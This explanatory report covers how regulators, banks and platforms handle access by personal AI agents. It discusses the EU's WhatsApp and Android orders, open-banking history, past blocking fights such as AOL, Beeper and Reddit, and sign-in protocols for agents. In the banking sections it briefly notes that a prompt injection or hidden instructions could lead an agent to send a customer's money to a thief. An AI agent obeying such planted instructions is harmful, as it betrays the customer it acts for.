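The Commission opened its own case on December 4. The case initially excluded Italy, which had its own investigation, according to a Commission text reproduced by 1848. In February, the Commission told Meta that it intended to impose a temporary order. Meta readmitted the chatbots on March 4, but for a fee. The EU's competition chief, Teresa Ribera (2026), said in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* that the fee was so high that rivals remained shut out in practice. If Meta charged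 five cents a reply, for example, a user who received 20 replies a day would cost a chatbot's maker $30 a month.

On June 9 the European Commission gave Meta five working days to restore the old terms. *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) explains that the Commission didn't wait for a final decision because it had found an apparent abuse and an urgent risk of serious, irreparable harm. Meta was excluding rivals while the market for AI assistants was still forming. If Meta disobeys, it could be fined up to 10% of its yearly revenue, plus daily penalties. The order lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest.

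Meta called the decision "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay", in a statement quoted in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026). Meta's own earlier terms included free service messages, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, though it is fair to ask why OpenAI should use a paid business product for free. The full decision, published in October, rejected Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified excluding them.

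Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to Slaughter and May, the law firm advising it. An appeal doesn't suspend the order unless the court agrees, as it did after the Commission imposed a temporary order on the data company IMS Health in 2001. According to Steptoe, the court suspended that order within months because it doubted the legal case and thought the harm could be repaired.

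Even if the order survives, it does little for personal agents, because it only restored people's ability to message chatbots on WhatsApp. A traveler in Paris can message ChatGPT there, but ChatGPT can't read the traveler's chat with a friend or reply from the traveler's account.

### The Android features that Gemini uses

The Commission's Android case is much closer to what agents need. Under Article 6(7) of the DMA, Google must give other developers free and effective access to the Android features that its own services use. On January 27, 2026, the Commission opened proceedings to specify what this means for AI assistants. Such proceedings end in a binding decision. They don't accuse the company of breaking the law and can't lead to a fine, but a company that ignores the decision risks being fined in a separate case.

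The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* describes the July 16 decision, which covers 11 features. The most important for agents are App Functions and screen automation, which runs in a separate virtual window while the user does something else. Others let an assistant respond to a spoken phrase, see what is on the screen, or keep working in the background. An agent needs several of these at once. For example, an agent that could operate a supermarket's app would often leave an order half finished if Android shut it down whenever the screen went dark.

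App developers will keep some control over what agents do. An assistant can use App Functions only for tasks that both the developer and the user have chosen to make available. For screen automation, the Commission mentions only the user's consent. That seems to let a traveler's agent operate an airline's app without the airline's permission. But the decision binds Google, not the airline, so the airline can still ban or block agents.

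Google has until August 1, 2027, to open most of the features, and another year to let several assistants listen for their own spoken phrases at once. App Functions and screen automation are among five "restricted" features, for which Google may require an assistant to pass a privacy and security certification. Applications for certification open on May 1, 2027, and each assessment must finish within four weeks.

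Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) objects that this lets Google judge its competitors. The Commission says independent bodies will certify assistants along with Google, but Google approves those bodies, can revoke certificates, and chooses who hears appeals. Google can also suspend a certified assistant if there is a "consistent body of evidence" of harmful practices, but there is no clear standard for that evidence. In an earlier decision on Apple, the Commission said that a gatekeeper should not have discretion over who benefits from the same duty, and that lawmakers had rejected security as a separate excuse.

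The Apple decision mostly concerned products like headphones. I expect an agent that reads and operates every app to need more checks than they do.

Some certification is therefore reasonable, but Google shouldn't control so much of it. Putting Gemini through the same assessment and publishing the results would be a simple safeguard. The final terms also need to cover changes to an assistant's AI model. If each change required a new four-week assessment, an assistant that changed models every two months could be under assessment nearly half the time.

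Google challenged the decision at the General Court in September, but the deadlines still apply for now. Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data* reports that Google argues the order would weaken privacy safeguards and create security risks.

### What EU law gives a person who wants an agent

The DMA's duty to open up features covers operating systems and virtual assistants, not websites. Amazon is a gatekeeper for its marketplace, but this duty doesn't require it to let Muse shop there. The DMA's data portability duty does apply to the marketplace, so a customer can have Amazon continuously send their data to a company of their choice for free. An agent could use this to find out which batteries the customer bought last year, but not to order more.

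The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives people similar rights over data from connected products such as cars and thermostats. A driver could have a car's mileage and fault codes sent to an agent that arranges repairs. The driver couldn't choose Muse, because the Data Act bars gatekeepers from receiving data this way. The Act also doesn't cover airline accounts, and it gives people access to a product's data but doesn't let them control the product.

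| Rule | Who must comply | What it can give an agent | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMA, interoperability | Gatekeepers' operating systems and virtual assistants | The features that the platform's own assistant uses | Shops and other websites |
| DMA, data portability | Gatekeepers' designated services | A continuous copy of the user's data | Placing or changing orders |
| Data Act | Makers of connected products and providers of related services | Data from the user's products | Web accounts and control of the product |
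| Article 102 | Dominant companies | Access, if a regulator or court orders it | Companies without a dominant position |

Booking.com is a gatekeeper, so a traveler can have it send their hotel bookings to an agent automatically. If the traveler books directly with a small hotel or most airlines, none of these rules gives the agent comparable access. Separate rules require banks to open some account data.

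### British, American and Chinese approaches

Britain has a power better suited to agents. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers require businesses to share a customer's data with an authorized company and to let that company act for the customer. In principle, ministers could use it to make airlines accept changes from a traveler's agent, even if no airline is dominant. But they would first have to write regulations for each sector. For the largest platforms, Britain has a system more like the DMA. In October 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority designated Apple and Google for their mobile platforms, which allows it to impose requirements on each company, including on interoperability.

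The US Congress has considered giving people a right to have an agent act for them on social media and messaging platforms, but not on shopping or airline sites. The ACCESS Act, which senators first introduced in 2019, would have let users of large platforms delegate control of their accounts to an outside company registered with the Federal Trade Commission. The bill did not pass then or when senators reintroduced it. A 2025 Utah law requires social media companies to let users move their data and connect with other services.

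AEI argues that lawmakers should leave room for experiments and not choose a single technical standard. It also quotes the economist John Horton, who wants people concerned about platform power to act before practices settle. A law can meet both concerns by setting out what an agent may do and what it must disclose, without prescribing the technology.

Shortly after the Doubao phone launched, industry contacts told Sacks that Chinese regulators were watching how it worked in practice before deciding whether to intervene. Internet platforms, phone makers and state-owned telecom companies were competing to shape the standards. Some services had already begun to open up. For example, Alibaba's Gaode Map supported a common protocol for connecting AI models to other software, while Meituan did not.

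In 2016 a Beijing court ruled against Maimai, a professional networking app that had taken user data from the social network Weibo, holding that Maimai needed permission from Weibo as well as from the users. If courts applied that reasoning to phone agents, WeChat could refuse an agent even when the user had authorized it. ByteDance's protocol is slightly more favorable to agents, because it eventually treats an app's silence as consent.

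Chinese regulators can also move fast. In September 2021 the industry ministry told Tencent, Alibaba and others to stop blocking links to one another's services, and gave them about a week to begin. WeChat then started allowing such links in private chats. Opening an app to an agent is technically harder and riskier than opening a link, but the episode shows the government can change what the large apps allow without a long antitrust case.

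### The platforms' objections

Platforms argue that forced access endangers users. Apple (2026) told the Commission that its draft measures for Android would create unjustifiable privacy and security risks, including accidental recording by assistants that listen for a spoken phrase. Apple has the same kind of duty on iPhones, so it benefits if the duty is interpreted narrowly. But people without that interest share some of the concern. Sacks notes that Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, has warned that agents threaten the separation between apps and the operating system. An agent that can read Signal messages on the screen gets around their encryption.

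Critics of the platforms can answer that Gemini creates the same danger, and that the Commission's decision mainly requires Google to share a power it already gives itself. This is a good answer to a platform that refuses access only to competitors, but a weaker one to Whittaker, who could reply that neither Gemini nor its rivals should have such access. More assistants also give attackers more companies to target, even if each is as careful as Google.

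The investment argument is that companies will build less if they have to share what they build with rivals for free. This is somewhat persuasive for new features, because Google must offer any additions to the 11 features to other assistants at the same time as to its own assistant. Google could respond by delaying those additions in Europe, as Apple did with several iPhone features. The argument is less persuasive for WhatsApp's API, which Meta built and opened before it had a chatbot to protect.

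Deciding who is responsible for an agent's mistakes is a harder problem. Chinese banks couldn't distinguish the Doubao agent's actions from the customer's, according to Sacks. If a regulator made a bank admit such an agent, the bank might have to refund a mistaken transfer without knowing whether the agent or the customer caused it. The agent's maker should pay for the refund if the agent ignored the customer's instructions, and the bank should be able to demand a record of those instructions. Neither the WhatsApp order nor the Android decision had to address this, because neither forces a bank or shop to accept an agent's transactions.

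### How often and how fast regulators act

The Commission's temporary order against Meta was only its second since it gained its current power to issue them in 2004, as Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point* points out. The first was against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. Ribera said the Commission would issue another in similar circumstances.

| Action | Start | Binding order | Time to order | Access due |
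|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, WhatsApp | Meta's announcement, October 15, 2025 | Late December 2025 | 10 weeks | Before the ban took effect |
| Brazil, WhatsApp | The same announcement | January 12, 2026 | 13 weeks | Before the ban took effect, though court action followed |
| Commission, WhatsApp | The same announcement | June 9, 2026 | 34 weeks | Within five working days |
| Commission, Android | Proceedings opened January 27, 2026 | July 16, 2026 | 24 weeks | August 1, 2027, for most features |

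These are fast by the standards of competition law. The Commission's earlier antitrust case over Android ended in July 2026 after eight years, according to *Google loses final appeal over record €4.1 billion EU Android fine* (Stanciuc, 2026). But agents change faster. Amazon blocked Muse 12 days after its launch, and within three months Muse had retail partners in two countries. In February 2026, Google announced that Gemini would operate other companies' apps, about 17 months before Google has to let certified rivals do the same in Europe. Gemini's lead in Europe may be shorter, since the feature began in the United States and Korea.

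Regulators have acted fastest when they only had to restore access that a platform had just withdrawn, because nobody had to build anything. They can therefore help an agent that loses an official interface it already had. An agent that never had one may wait more than a year, even if the platform is a gatekeeper. It would need a new law for the sector to get access to United or a mid-sized bank.

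## How earlier fights over unofficial access ended

Banking, at least in Europe and Britain, already has the kind of sector law that agents lack in other industries. The law grew out of a long dispute over software that logged in with customers' passwords, as many agents do now. American banks have fought the same software since 1999, and the United States still has no rule in force. Messaging services, social networks, games, publishers and airlines have also faced uninvited software that worked for their users, and their disputes ended in very different ways.

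### Bank passwords on another company's server

In 1999, Yodlee and other start-ups began offering to show all of a customer's accounts on one page, which no bank did. The customer gave the start-up a username and password for each bank, and its software logged in regularly and copied the balances from the bank's pages into its own database. Customers had to trust the start-up, because the same passwords could be used to move their money. Sharing them also usually broke the bank's terms.

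First Union, a large American bank, sued a bill-payment company over this kind of access at the end of 1999, but the dispute produced no ruling that other banks could use. Citibank instead licensed Yodlee's software for its own website. In 2001 the federal regulator of national banks published guidance on how to run such services safely. Most banks tolerated the software for more than a decade. The companies behind it, which became known as aggregators, bore most of the cost because they had to repair their programs whenever a bank redesigned its pages.

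Banks became less tolerant as budgeting apps such as Mint became popular. In late 2015, JPMorgan, Wells Fargo and Bank of America interrupted some aggregators' access, citing security and the load on their servers, and some customers' apps stopped updating. In his letter to shareholders the following spring, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, warned that aggregators took more data than they needed and kept taking it after customers had stopped using an app. He added that if someone misused a password a customer had shared, the customer could be responsible for the losses.

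The banks didn't keep the aggregators out for long. In January 2017, JPMorgan agreed to give Intuit, which owned Mint, access through an API. The next year it signed a similar agreement with Plaid, an aggregator that connects thousands of apps to banks. Under these agreements, an app sends the customer to the bank's login page, where the customer chooses which accounts to share. The bank then gives the aggregator a token instead of the password, and the customer can cancel one app without affecting the others.

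Customers gained a safer and more reliable connection, but the bank could now choose which data to provide and cut off an individual app. Customers saw what a cutoff could mean in 2019, when a security upgrade at PNC stopped many of them from linking their accounts to the payment app Venmo. PNC suggested Zelle, a rival service it owned jointly with other banks. In 2020, JPMorgan announced that it would end password-based access by outside apps, about five years after the first big blocks and two decades after Yodlee began.

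The banks paid to build the APIs, which smaller banks found harder to afford, and the aggregators paid to switch to them. The Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data* (2025) notes that APIs are most common at larger banks and that some screen scraping continues. It also cites an estimate that at least 100 million American consumers had authorized outside access to their financial data by 2024.

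### Europe and Britain made banks open up

Sofort, a German payment company, went further than the American aggregators when it began letting shoppers pay by bank transfer without leaving an online shop's checkout in 2005. Shoppers typed their banking PIN and a one-time code into Sofort's page, and Sofort logged in and made the transfer. The German banks' standard terms forbade customers from entering these codes on other companies' sites. In 2016, Germany's competition authority ruled that those terms illegally restricted competition. The banks had defended them as a security measure, but the authority found they weren't a necessary part of a consistent security policy.

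By then the EU had adopted its second payment services directive, PSD2, which took effect in January 2018. It gave licensed companies the right to read a customer's payment accounts and start payments from them if the customer agreed. Banks couldn't require a contract first, which in practice also stopped them from charging for basic access. Detailed security rules followed in September 2019, about 14 years after Sofort began and six years after the European Commission proposed the directive.

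Those rules kept a form of screen scraping as a backup. If a bank's API didn't work properly, a licensed company could use the bank's ordinary customer pages, as long as it identified itself. Regulators could exempt a bank with a good API from offering the backup, which gave banks a reason to make their APIs work.

Some access disappeared. The directive covered payment accounts but not most savings and investment accounts, which aggregators had also been scraping. At first, customers had to reconfirm their identity with the bank every 90 days, so software running in the background kept losing its connection. Unlicensed companies had no right of access. An AI agent's maker would need a license or a licensed partner.

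PSD2 also dealt with mistaken and fraudulent payments. If a customer says they never authorized a payment that an outside company started, the bank has to refund the customer promptly. It can then recover the money from the company if the company was at fault. The company has to prove that its own part of the transaction worked properly, which matters because the bank can't see what happened inside the company's software.

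Britain moved faster because its competition authority could order particular banks to act. In August 2016, it told the nine largest providers of current accounts to build common APIs and pay for the body that wrote the standards. The first APIs went live 17 months later, in January 2018. Six of the nine banks had completed the program by January 2023. By 2024, more than 10 million people and businesses were using the system. Customers paid nothing directly, though banks may have recovered some of the cost in other ways.

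### The unfinished American rule

Congress gave Americans a right to their financial data in section 1033 of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, but left the details to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The CFPB released an outline of its proposals more than 12 years later, on October 27, 2022, according to its *Personal Financial Data Rights*. It finished the rule in October 2024.

The rule required banks with at least $850 million in assets to share account terms and 24 months of transactions, for free, with companies that a customer had authorized. Those companies could use the data only as reasonably needed to provide the service the customer had chosen, and their permission to collect it lasted a year. The Congressional Research Service points out that the rule didn't change who pays for fraud. The rule also didn't require banks to carry out an outside company's instructions, so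 an agent could read a balance but had no right to move money.

Banking groups sued on the day the CFPB finished the rule. The agency's new leadership agreed that the rule was unlawful, then decided in July 2025 to rewrite it. On October 29, 2025, a federal court in Kentucky paused the compliance deadlines and barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule in the meantime. The Southwest Public Policy Institute, which opposes the rule, reports that the court's concerns included the agency's reading of "consumer". The 2024 definition included guardians and others who act for a customer. The CFPB is reconsidering who may count as a customer's representative, and its decision could determine whether a personal agent qualifies.

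The rewritten proposal reached the White House for review in early August 2026. It was still there in October, according to Bloom Credit's *Where Section 1033 Actually Stands* (2026), and an appeals court had paused the related appeals. The review normally takes up to 90 days, which would have ended in early November. The CFPB can publish its proposal and invite comments only after the review, so a final rule is unlikely soon.

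Fees are the main dispute. PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026) describes an option that would let a bank charge after a certain number of free requests. This could be costly for agents. Suppose the first 100 requests a month were free and each further one cost a cent. A budgeting app checking an account twice a day would pay nothing, but an agent checking it hourly would make 720 requests in 30 days and owe $6.20.

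Berry's *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (2026) reports that experts expect either banks or financial technology companies to sue, depending on what the rule allows. Consumer groups want to keep the 2024 protections, including the ban on charging consumers (Consumer Federation of America's *CFA and AELP Urge CFPB to Maintain Core Protections in Section 1033*). The debate over fees has drawn attention away from duties that may matter more to agents. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026) expects much of the existing structure to survive, including banks' duty to build interfaces and outside companies' duty to protect data.

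New York may act first. Bills introduced there in March 2026 would ban fees for data transfers and cover small businesses as well as consumers, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Both bills were still in committee in October.

### JPMorgan's fees

On July 11, 2025, before there was a new rule, Bloomberg reported that JPMorgan would charge outside companies for customer data. Financial technology companies and aggregators asked the president to "protect open banking", and on July 29 the CFPB announced that it would write a new rule instead of simply abandoning the old one (Patomak's *CFPB Initiates New Rulemaking for Section 1033*).

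In September, JPMorgan and Plaid announced an agreement that included a "pricing structure", but they didn't disclose the prices. Plaid said its customers' current prices wouldn't change, so Plaid absorbed the cost at first. Within about two months, JPMorgan also had agreements with the other main aggregators.

The bank had a fair argument about costs. It said many requests came from software relying on permission the customer had given when signing up, rather than from a customer using an app at that moment. Each request uses the bank's servers, and an aggregator that pays nothing has little reason to limit them.

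However, the bank planned to charge payment companies the most, which suggests that costs weren't its only concern. The Congressional Research Service explains that JPMorgan earns fees when customers pay by card, and that payments straight from a bank account threaten this income. A bank might collect about $2 when a customer spends $100 on its credit card, and almost nothing on a bank transfer. An agent that looks for the cheapest way to pay would also threaten this income.

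The aggregators had gained reliable access in 2017 and 2018 by giving up password-based logins. That left them with less bargaining power in 2025, because they could no longer easily return to scraping if they disliked the price. A company that moves its agent from web pages to a platform's API takes the same risk unless a law or a long contract limits what the platform may charge.

### Banks and agents in October 2026

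On October 13, 2026, Jamie Dimon told investors that JPMorgan would not let just any outside agent into its systems. He called doing so "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan" (Hong, *'You don't want rogue agents'*, 2026). The bank said it stops any agent it detects using a customer's login details, but supports data sharing through open banking providers. PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents* (2026) adds that outside agents are not allowed to move money or pay bills.

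Muse can still be useful to a JPMorgan customer because users can share balances, transactions and investments with it through Plaid. The bank has blocked agents from acting in accounts but lets them read data through services such as Plaid. Most American banks allow or are moving toward this kind of read-only access, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. Morgan Stanley, Bank of America and Citi have also restricted outside agents.

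The broker Charles Schwab blocks agents that log in with a client's password, but its chief executive, Rick Wurster, said that AI models could connect through a server that Schwab controls. He also said that a growing number of clients were trading through AI models and APIs. Clients can't use these to move money. Cohen (2026), in *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*, reports that Schwab sees a particular agent try to log in 30 to 50 times a week. Wurster concluded that few clients want to give agents their credentials.

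That is a tiny number for a company with tens of millions of accounts, but it includes only the agents Schwab recognizes, and an assistant in the client's own browser is much harder to spot. Demand could also be low because agents don't work there yet or because clients don't trust agents with their savings. The figure shows that the block has hurt Schwab little so far, but it is weak evidence of what clients would do if agents became dependable.

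Other financial companies have chosen different limits. Robinhood announced in May 2026 that customers could connect outside agents to trade shares and make card purchases without approving each one. Scalable Capital in Germany lets AI assistants prepare trades, which the customer must approve, but not make payments or withdrawals. Schwab and Scalable both treat trades as less dangerous than transfers. This is sensible because a bad trade can lose money but leaves the rest in the customer's account, whereas a thief can quickly move transferred money out of reach.

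A shared password makes such limits impossible. An agent that has it can do everything the customer can, including changing the address to which the bank sends warnings. A Chase spokesperson told Mills that customers shouldn't give their passwords to anyone. Bank executives told her that they struggle to tell whether a customer authorized an agent. Some agents had contacted banks' call centers. The executives spoke anonymously, and Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms, so it is hard to know how often this happens.

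American liability rules make the problem worse. Suppose $2,000 leaves a customer's account. If a thief stole the password and the customer reports it within two business days, the customer normally loses at most $50 and the bank bears the rest. If the customer gave the password to an agent's maker and the agent paid the wrong person, the bank can argue that the customer authorized the agent and must bear the whole loss. If a prompt injection made the agent send the money to a thief, each side has a plausible argument. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to lawsuits.

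A bank might win such a case and still lose the customer, so it has good reason to block agents that log in with the customer's password. It has less reason to block an agent that uses a token with limited permissions, keeps a record of the customer's instructions and comes from a company that accepts liability for its own mistakes. European payment companies already work under similar conditions. American banks could let such agents pay a customer's regular bills, perhaps up to a few hundred dollars a month, before trusting them with larger transfers.

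### AOL and Apple shut out rival messaging programs

In July 1999, Microsoft released a messaging program that could also reach people on AOL Instant Messenger, then the most popular service in the United States. Users typed their AOL name and password into Microsoft's program, which connected to AOL's servers as if it were AOL's own program. AOL objected that Microsoft was asking people for their AOL passwords and began changing its servers to keep the program out. Microsoft repeatedly updated its program to get back in.

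AOL finally stopped Microsoft with what was in effect a crude form of attestation, a way to check that users were running AOL's own program. David Auerbach, a programmer on the Microsoft side, later recalled that AOL's servers exploited a security flaw in that program to make it send a particular reply. Microsoft's program lacked the flaw. To pass the check, Microsoft would have had to copy a dangerous bug, and it gave up in November.

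Smaller programs such as Trillian and Gaim kept connecting, with interruptions, because they had fewer users and volunteers or small teams kept repairing them. When AOL merged with Time Warner in 2001, American regulators made it agree not to offer advanced video messaging until it had opened its messaging system to rivals, but the condition didn't cover ordinary text messages. They dropped the condition in 2003. AOL opened an official interface to outside developers in 2006, when people already had many other ways to send messages. It closed its messaging service in 2017.

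The Android app Beeper Mini, which let people send messages through Apple's iMessage without an Apple device, lasted only 16 days after its launch on December 5, 2023. Apple blocked it within three days, saying that it used fake credentials and put users' privacy at risk. Beeper found several ways around the blocks, some of which needed registration data from a real Mac. By December 21 its last method needed an old, modified iPhone, and Beeper said it would stop trying. Apple controlled both the servers and the devices that could register with them, so each repair took Beeper much more work than each block took Apple.

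### Social apps lost their official interfaces

Twitter's early growth owed a lot to outside apps, which used its official API to show people's feeds. In March 2011, Twitter told developers to stop building apps that copied its main service. The next year it capped most new ones at 100,000 users. Older apps such as Tweetbot and Twitterrific survived until January 2023, when Twitter cut them off without warning and then changed its developer rules to forbid them. Their users had to switch to Twitter's own app or website, or leave Twitter.

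Reddit instead restricted access by charging for it. In April 2023 it announced fees for heavy use of its API, and it later set the price at $0.24 per 1,000 requests. Apollo, a popular iPhone app, made about 7 billion requests a month, so it would have owed $1.68 million a month, or about $20 million a year. Thousands of Reddit communities closed temporarily in protest, but Apollo shut down on June 30. A few apps continued by charging their users, and Reddit exempted some noncommercial apps made for disabled people.

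Apollo's developer estimated that an average user made 344 requests a day, which would have cost about $2.50 a month. Many users might have paid that, but the developer had already sold yearly subscriptions at lower prices and had only a month to adapt. The notice period therefore mattered as well as the price. A platform can offer an interface and still exclude most of the software that used it, as Meta did when it readmitted chatbots to WhatsApp for a high fee.

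The apps had registered for official access, so both companies could block them by cancelling their keys and didn't need to detect disguised software. Power Ventures had entered Facebook through users' accounts, and Facebook had to sue to stop it.

### Game bots, ad blockers and flight searches

In 2005, a company called MDY released Glider, a program that played World of Warcraft while the user was away. The game's maker, Blizzard, banned bots in its terms and used monitoring software called Warden to detect them, but MDY altered Glider to avoid detection. Blizzard won in a lower court, and MDY shut Glider down in March 2009.

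In December 2010, the Ninth Circuit held on appeal that players who broke the ban on bots had breached a contract but had not infringed Blizzard's copyright. MDY was still liable under the DMCA because it sold a tool for getting past Warden. An agent's maker that advertised a way past CAPTCHAs would run the same risk. The victory removed one supplier of bots, and Blizzard spent years suing others. Many customers supported Blizzard because players with bots can damage a game for everyone else.

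Ad blockers have lasted much longer. Adblock Plus, released in 2006, runs in the reader's browser and removes ads from pages the reader has already requested. German publishers sued its maker, and in 2018 Germany's highest civil court ruled that offering it was not unfair competition. The court reasoned that publishers could defend themselves by refusing readers who blocked their ads. Many tried this, but readers could often go to another site. Since 2011 the maker has also charged large advertisers to let through ads that meet its standards, so it has received some of the money that sites hoped to keep.

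The dispute isn't over. In July 2025 the same court revived a copyright claim by the publisher Axel Springer and sent it back to a lower court. Google has meanwhile limited what extensions can do in Chrome, which has weakened some blockers. Chrome's users can switch to another browser, but many won't. Similarly, websites can't easily stop an assistant in the user's browser, but the browser's maker can.

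Airlines at first sued companies that compared their fares. In 2003, American Airlines won a court order in Texas against FareChase, whose software let travel agents search airline websites. Most airlines later supplied fares to comparison sites through reservation systems or direct agreements. The sites typically send the traveler to the airline to book, and the airline pays for the referral.

For about two decades, Southwest kept its fares off most comparison sites and sued several companies that took them anyway. It had low fares and loyal customers, so it could do without travelers who never visited its website. In 2024, while under pressure to increase revenue, it put its fares on Google Flights. Ryanair made its approved agreements with booking agencies the same year, and neither airline was acting on a court order.

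### Comparing the cases

The table shows how long each fight took to reach a fairly stable result, counting from the first open dispute, or from the software's launch if the dispute began immediately. Some of these dates are matters of judgment.

| Case | Measure used | End state | Time to settle | What mainly decided it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank data, large banks | Temporary blocks, then tokens | Channeled, increasingly for a fee | 5 years from the 2015 blocks; federal rule still unsettled | Technical cost and customers' demand for apps |
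| Bank payments in Germany and the EU | Terms against sharing codes | Channeled | 14 years | Law |
| UK open banking | Order to nine banks | Channeled | 17 months from the order to the first APIs | Law |
| Microsoft's program on AOL | Server changes and a hidden test | Blocked | 4 months | Technical cost |
| Small messaging programs on AOL | Occasional server changes | Tolerated, later partly channeled | About 6 years | Technical cost and users' ability to leave |
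| Beeper Mini on iMessage | Checks on registration data | Blocked | 16 days | Technical cost |
| Twitter apps | User caps, then canceled keys | Blocked | 12 years | Twitter's control of the API |
| Reddit apps | Fees | Channeled, but most large apps closed | 10 weeks | Price |
| Glider in World of Warcraft | Detection and a lawsuit | Blocked; other bots continued | 4 years | Law |
| Ad blockers | Detection, lawsuits and browser limits | Mostly tolerated | 20 years and continuing | Users' control of the browser and ability to leave |
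| Flight comparison | Lawsuits and blocks | Mostly channeled | About 20 years for Southwest | Price and travelers' ability to leave |

The table covers well-documented disputes in which software acted for individual users. They were chosen to include blocked, tolerated and channeled cases, so the share of rows with each result doesn't show how often that result happens. The banking cases also influenced one another, as did Twitter's and Reddit's decisions, so the table has fewer independent examples than rows.

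Any list of famous disputes probably makes blocking look more common than it is. Suppose 100 services face uninvited software, 80 ignore it and 20 fight it, and 12 of the fights end in a block. A list of the fights would show that 60% ended in a block, though only 12% of all the services blocked the software. Password managers fill in logins on millions of websites without permission, and most of those sites have never objected. But nobody records the apps that developers never built for fear of a block, which biases the list in the other direction.

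How long a dispute lasted depended heavily on whether the platform controlled something the outside software needed. Apple and Reddit did, and they ended their disputes within weeks. When the software could use a customer's password or run in the customer's browser, the dispute usually lasted years. Glider also fits this pattern, since Blizzard needed a court to stop it.

Fights over AI agents could end differently, because small technical changes are much less useful against agents than against earlier software. AOL could break Microsoft's program by changing a message format, and aggregators had to rewrite their code when a bank moved a table, but a capable agent can read the new page and continue. A device check like Apple's would still work against agents.

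An agent also does many jobs. An Apollo user who lost the app could still read Reddit, and the loss affected nothing else. Someone whose agent manages their travel, shopping and bills may notice each service that refuses it and prefer those that don't. This gives customers more reason to leave a platform, but if too many important services block the agent, they could give up on it instead.

The companies behind agents are larger than Beeper or the early aggregators, and they can offer platforms customers, advertising or payment in return for access. But size alone didn't help Microsoft against AOL. Meta has already had more success negotiating with Walmart than refusing to leave Amazon.

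The clearest limit of the banking precedent is that agents can make different kinds of mistakes than the aggregators did. The aggregators mainly copied balances with fixed programs, so a bank could predict what they would do, and a failure usually produced a wrong number. An agent chooses its own steps, and instructions hidden by a stranger can change them. Banks took years to agree on safe ways to share data even with the simpler software. They may open read-only access to agents much faster, since the tokens and contracts already exist, but the aggregators' history gives little guidance on when banks will let an agent spend money.

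## Protocols that let agents sign in as agents

American banks and aggregators replaced shared passwords with tokens through contracts between companies that already knew each other. A personal agent may have to deal with a shop its maker has never heard of. Since 2025, companies have published several protocols that let an agent and a website establish, without a contract, whose agent is visiting, which customer sent it, and what the customer has allowed it to do. A protocol can establish one of these facts without the others, so a shop might be certain that the agent is Muse but not know which Meta user wants a refund.

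### Signing a web request

Web Bot Auth lets a site verify whose agent is visiting. Suppose a traveler's cloud agent opens an airline's fare page. The agent's maker has created a pair of keys and published the public one at a standard address on its website. The agent uses the private key to sign a short text that contains the airline's domain name, the time and an expiry time. It sends the signature and the public key's address with its request. The airline, or a company such as Cloudflare that filters its traffic, fetches the key and checks the signature.

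A scraper can copy the agent's user-agent string, but it can't sign requests as the agent without the private key. It also can't take a signature the agent made for a hotel's site and reuse it on another site, because the signature covers the domain name. Apple's Private Access Tokens verify a device without revealing whose it is, whereas Web Bot Auth identifies the agent's maker.

The draft standard doesn't require the agent to sign the page's full address or the contents of a form, so someone who intercepted a request could attach its signature to a different request to the same airline until the signature expired. Encryption makes interception difficult, and the airline can reject reused signatures if the signed text includes a single-use number.

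The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group on Web Bot Auth in 2025. The protocol was still a draft in October 2026, according to *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* (2026), a comparison by the independent website poppy.md. Companies already use it. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests, and Cloudflare and Akamai can check such signatures for the sites they protect. Amazon's cloud business offers signing to customers who run agents in its browsers.

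The method suits agents that run on a company's servers better than agents that run on a customer's laptop. If a maker put its private key in every copy of a browser extension, anyone could install the extension and extract the key. The maker could instead sign each request on its own servers, or give each copy a separate key and vouch for it. Either way, it would need some way to check that the software requesting a signature was its own.

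### Exchanging a jacket

The Personal Agent Protocol, nicknamed Poppy, mainly covers the customer and the customer's permission. Meta and Sierra, a start-up that sells customer-service agents to companies, announced it on October 6, 2026, 16 days after Amazon blocked Muse. They published draft 0.1 three days later and version 1.0 in mid-November. Personal Agent Protocol's *An open protocol for every company and every personal agent* describes a customer who asks an agent called Atlas to return a jacket from an imaginary shop, Manzanita Supply, because it isn't warm enough.

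Atlas fetches a file called poppy.json from a fixed address on Manzanita's website. The file names the company and its sign-in server, and lists the ways an agent can deal with the company. These may include an API, ordinary web pages and a conversation with the company's own agent. Atlas then asks the sign-in server which websites it serves. If a copycat shop's file pointed to Manzanita's real server, the server's list wouldn't include the copycat's domain, and Atlas would stop.

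Atlas can ask about the returns policy as a guest, but the customer must sign in, normally on Manzanita's own page, before Atlas can see the order. As with the banks' tokens, Atlas never gets the password, and the customer chooses what Atlas may do. The sign-in uses OAuth, the standard behind most "Sign in with Google" buttons.

Draft 0.1 offered only read and write access, but version 1.0 lets a company define its own scopes. PyTorchKR's *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026) ("Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 released") reproduces an example from the specification in which "orders:read" shows orders and returns, "orders:write" lets the agent exchange items or change bookings, and a separate scope covers saved addresses. The example file also marks "orders:write" as able to cause irreversible changes, so an agent can warn its user before requesting that scope.

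Once the customer agrees, Atlas gets a short-lived session token. With each request, Atlas has to prove that it holds the matching private key, so a thief who copied only the token couldn't use it. The exception is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect AI models to other software, where the token is enough by itself but works at only one server address. *Personal Agent Protocol 0.11* (Charles, 2026) describes software that implements draft 0.1 for both agents and companies.

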